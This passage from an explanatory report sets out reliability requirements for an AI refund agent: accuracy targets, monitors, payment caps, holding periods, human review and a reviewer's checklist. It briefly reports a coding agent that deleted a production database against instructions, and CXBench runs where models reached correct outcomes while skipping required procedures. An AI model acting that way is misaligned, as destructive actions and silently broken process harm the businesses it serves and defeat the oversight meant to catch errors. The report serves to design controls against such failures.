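Testers who check only the final result can miss violations too. In *CXBench* (2026), seven models each attempted 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. They reached the right outcome in 69.29% of the 840 runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.81%. About four of every five successful runs broke a procedural rule. The refund shop's testers should check the agent's steps as well as the amounts it paid, because skipping an identity check might do no harm in a test but could later send money to a thief.

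Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern. Even at 99.999%, an agent that takes a million actions a year gets ten wrong. The shop could ignore ten overpayments of $5, but ten of $5,000 would exceed the limit in its integrity requirement a hundredfold.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that engineers can yet apply a classical failure probability to agents. Such a probability requires a definition of failure, a known mix of requests and fixed operating conditions, and the field has agreed on none of these. The refund specification can define failure and operating conditions because the agent has one task and one way to pay, and the shop's records supply the mix of requests. The probability still becomes outdated when the customers, the policy or the model changes. Even a first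 version of these definitions would be much harder to write for a general assistant that browses the web.

### Ways to close the gap

More testing could close the remaining gap, which is a factor of 100. If the agent handled 300,000 requests without a hazardous error and the monitor caught the same 300 test errors, the results would support a rate of 1 in 10 million. At one minute per request, reviewers would need 5,000 hours, and they would have to repeat the work after each model update. The shop can also change the system or the target.

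**A cap on payments** changes the function line. If the payment system rejects any payment over $500 from the agent, no single payment by the agent can be hazardous. Clerks would decide the larger refunds. If 4% of requests concern orders worth more than $500, clerks would handle as many as 40,000 more requests a year, and availability would fall to about 91%. Clerks can overpay too, so the shop still needs to measure their errors.

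The payment system has to enforce the cap, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stay under it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite instructions forbidding it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one agent access to email, purchasing and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. The agent's login should therefore not have permission to change the cap.

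Even if the shop also set a daily limit on total refunds, small errors could add up. With an average refund of $60, correct refunds would total up to $164,000 a day, so a limit of $250,000 would still allow at least $86,000 in wrong refunds. The shop would need a separate requirement for total losses.

**A holding period** of 24 hours allows a longer time to alert, because a nightly comparison with warehouse and bank records can still stop a hazardous payment. The benefit depends on how many of the monitor's missed errors the nightly check catches. If it catches 90%, the limit falls from ten hazardous payments a year to one. The 300 test errors can't establish that percentage, because the monitor missed none of them.

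A second monitor, a rule-based check against the order record, blocks any refund larger than what the customer paid for the order minus earlier refunds. This addresses part of the most common problem in the study, wrong payments, which include refunds of more than the customer paid. But the rule won't reduce the number of undetected errors if the first monitor misses only refunds on items that the policy excludes.

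The rule still makes testing more efficient because it restricts hazardous payments to orders worth more than $500. These orders make up 4% of requests, so testers can run all 3,000 trials on them. If they find no hazardous errors, the limit is 4% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 25,000 actions. Multiplying by the monitor's miss rate gives 1 in 2.5 million. With 12,000 such trials, the result is 1 in 10 million, which meets the target.

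This calculation assumes that the order records are correct, that the agent can't edit them, and that the 300 test errors are representative. It also averages over cheap and expensive orders. For a request about an expensive order, the limit would be only 1 in 400,000. The average is acceptable here because the shop bears its own losses.

Human review of a share of payments works best when the shop chooses them by size. If clerks check a random tenth of payments and catch every error among them, the limit falls only from ten hazardous payments a year to nine. Random review is more useful for measuring how often the agent and the monitor are wrong on the same payment.

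If clerks review every payment over $500, they will check every one that could be hazardous. With the order-record rule in force, they would do at most 40,000 reviews a year, which would take 2,000 hours at three minutes each. The shop reaches its target if clerks miss no more than 1 in 100 of the errors that the monitor missed. But they would see at most one such error in about 4,000 reviews, so the shop should test their attention with planted errors.

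**A weaker target** changes the integrity risk itself. The owners could accept 1 in 100,000, which the tests already support at about 90% confidence. If a hazardous payment costs the shop $900 on average, ten a year cost $9,000. Preventing them with 2,000 hours of review would save less than $5 per hour, so the weaker target may well be the better choice for this shop. The specification should state this target and the ten hazardous payments a year it allows. If the author instead kept 1 in 10 million and raised the alert limit until the tests seemed to support it, the shop could lose just as much money without the owners having agreed to that risk.

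### A reviewer's checklist

| Line | Question |
|---|---|
| Function | What can the agent's login do beyond the stated task? |
| Accuracy | Did the testers measure it on the shop's own requests? |
| Hazardous error | Would two reviewers with the same records agree on whether a payment counts? |
| Alert limit | How much could the shop lose in a day through errors just below it? |
| Unit of exposure | How many actions will the agent take in a year? |
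| Integrity risk | How many hazardous payments a year does it allow, and who accepted that number? |
| Conditions covered | How does the system recognize a request outside them? |
| Time to alert | Can money leave if the monitor crashes? |
| Fallback | Does the shop have enough clerks on its busiest day, and how often do they make mistakes? |
| Availability | Does the figure include only requests that the agent handles while meeting the other requirements? |
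| Continuity | What happens to a refund if the agent stops halfway? |
| Evidence | Where did the test errors come from, and did the current agent make them? |
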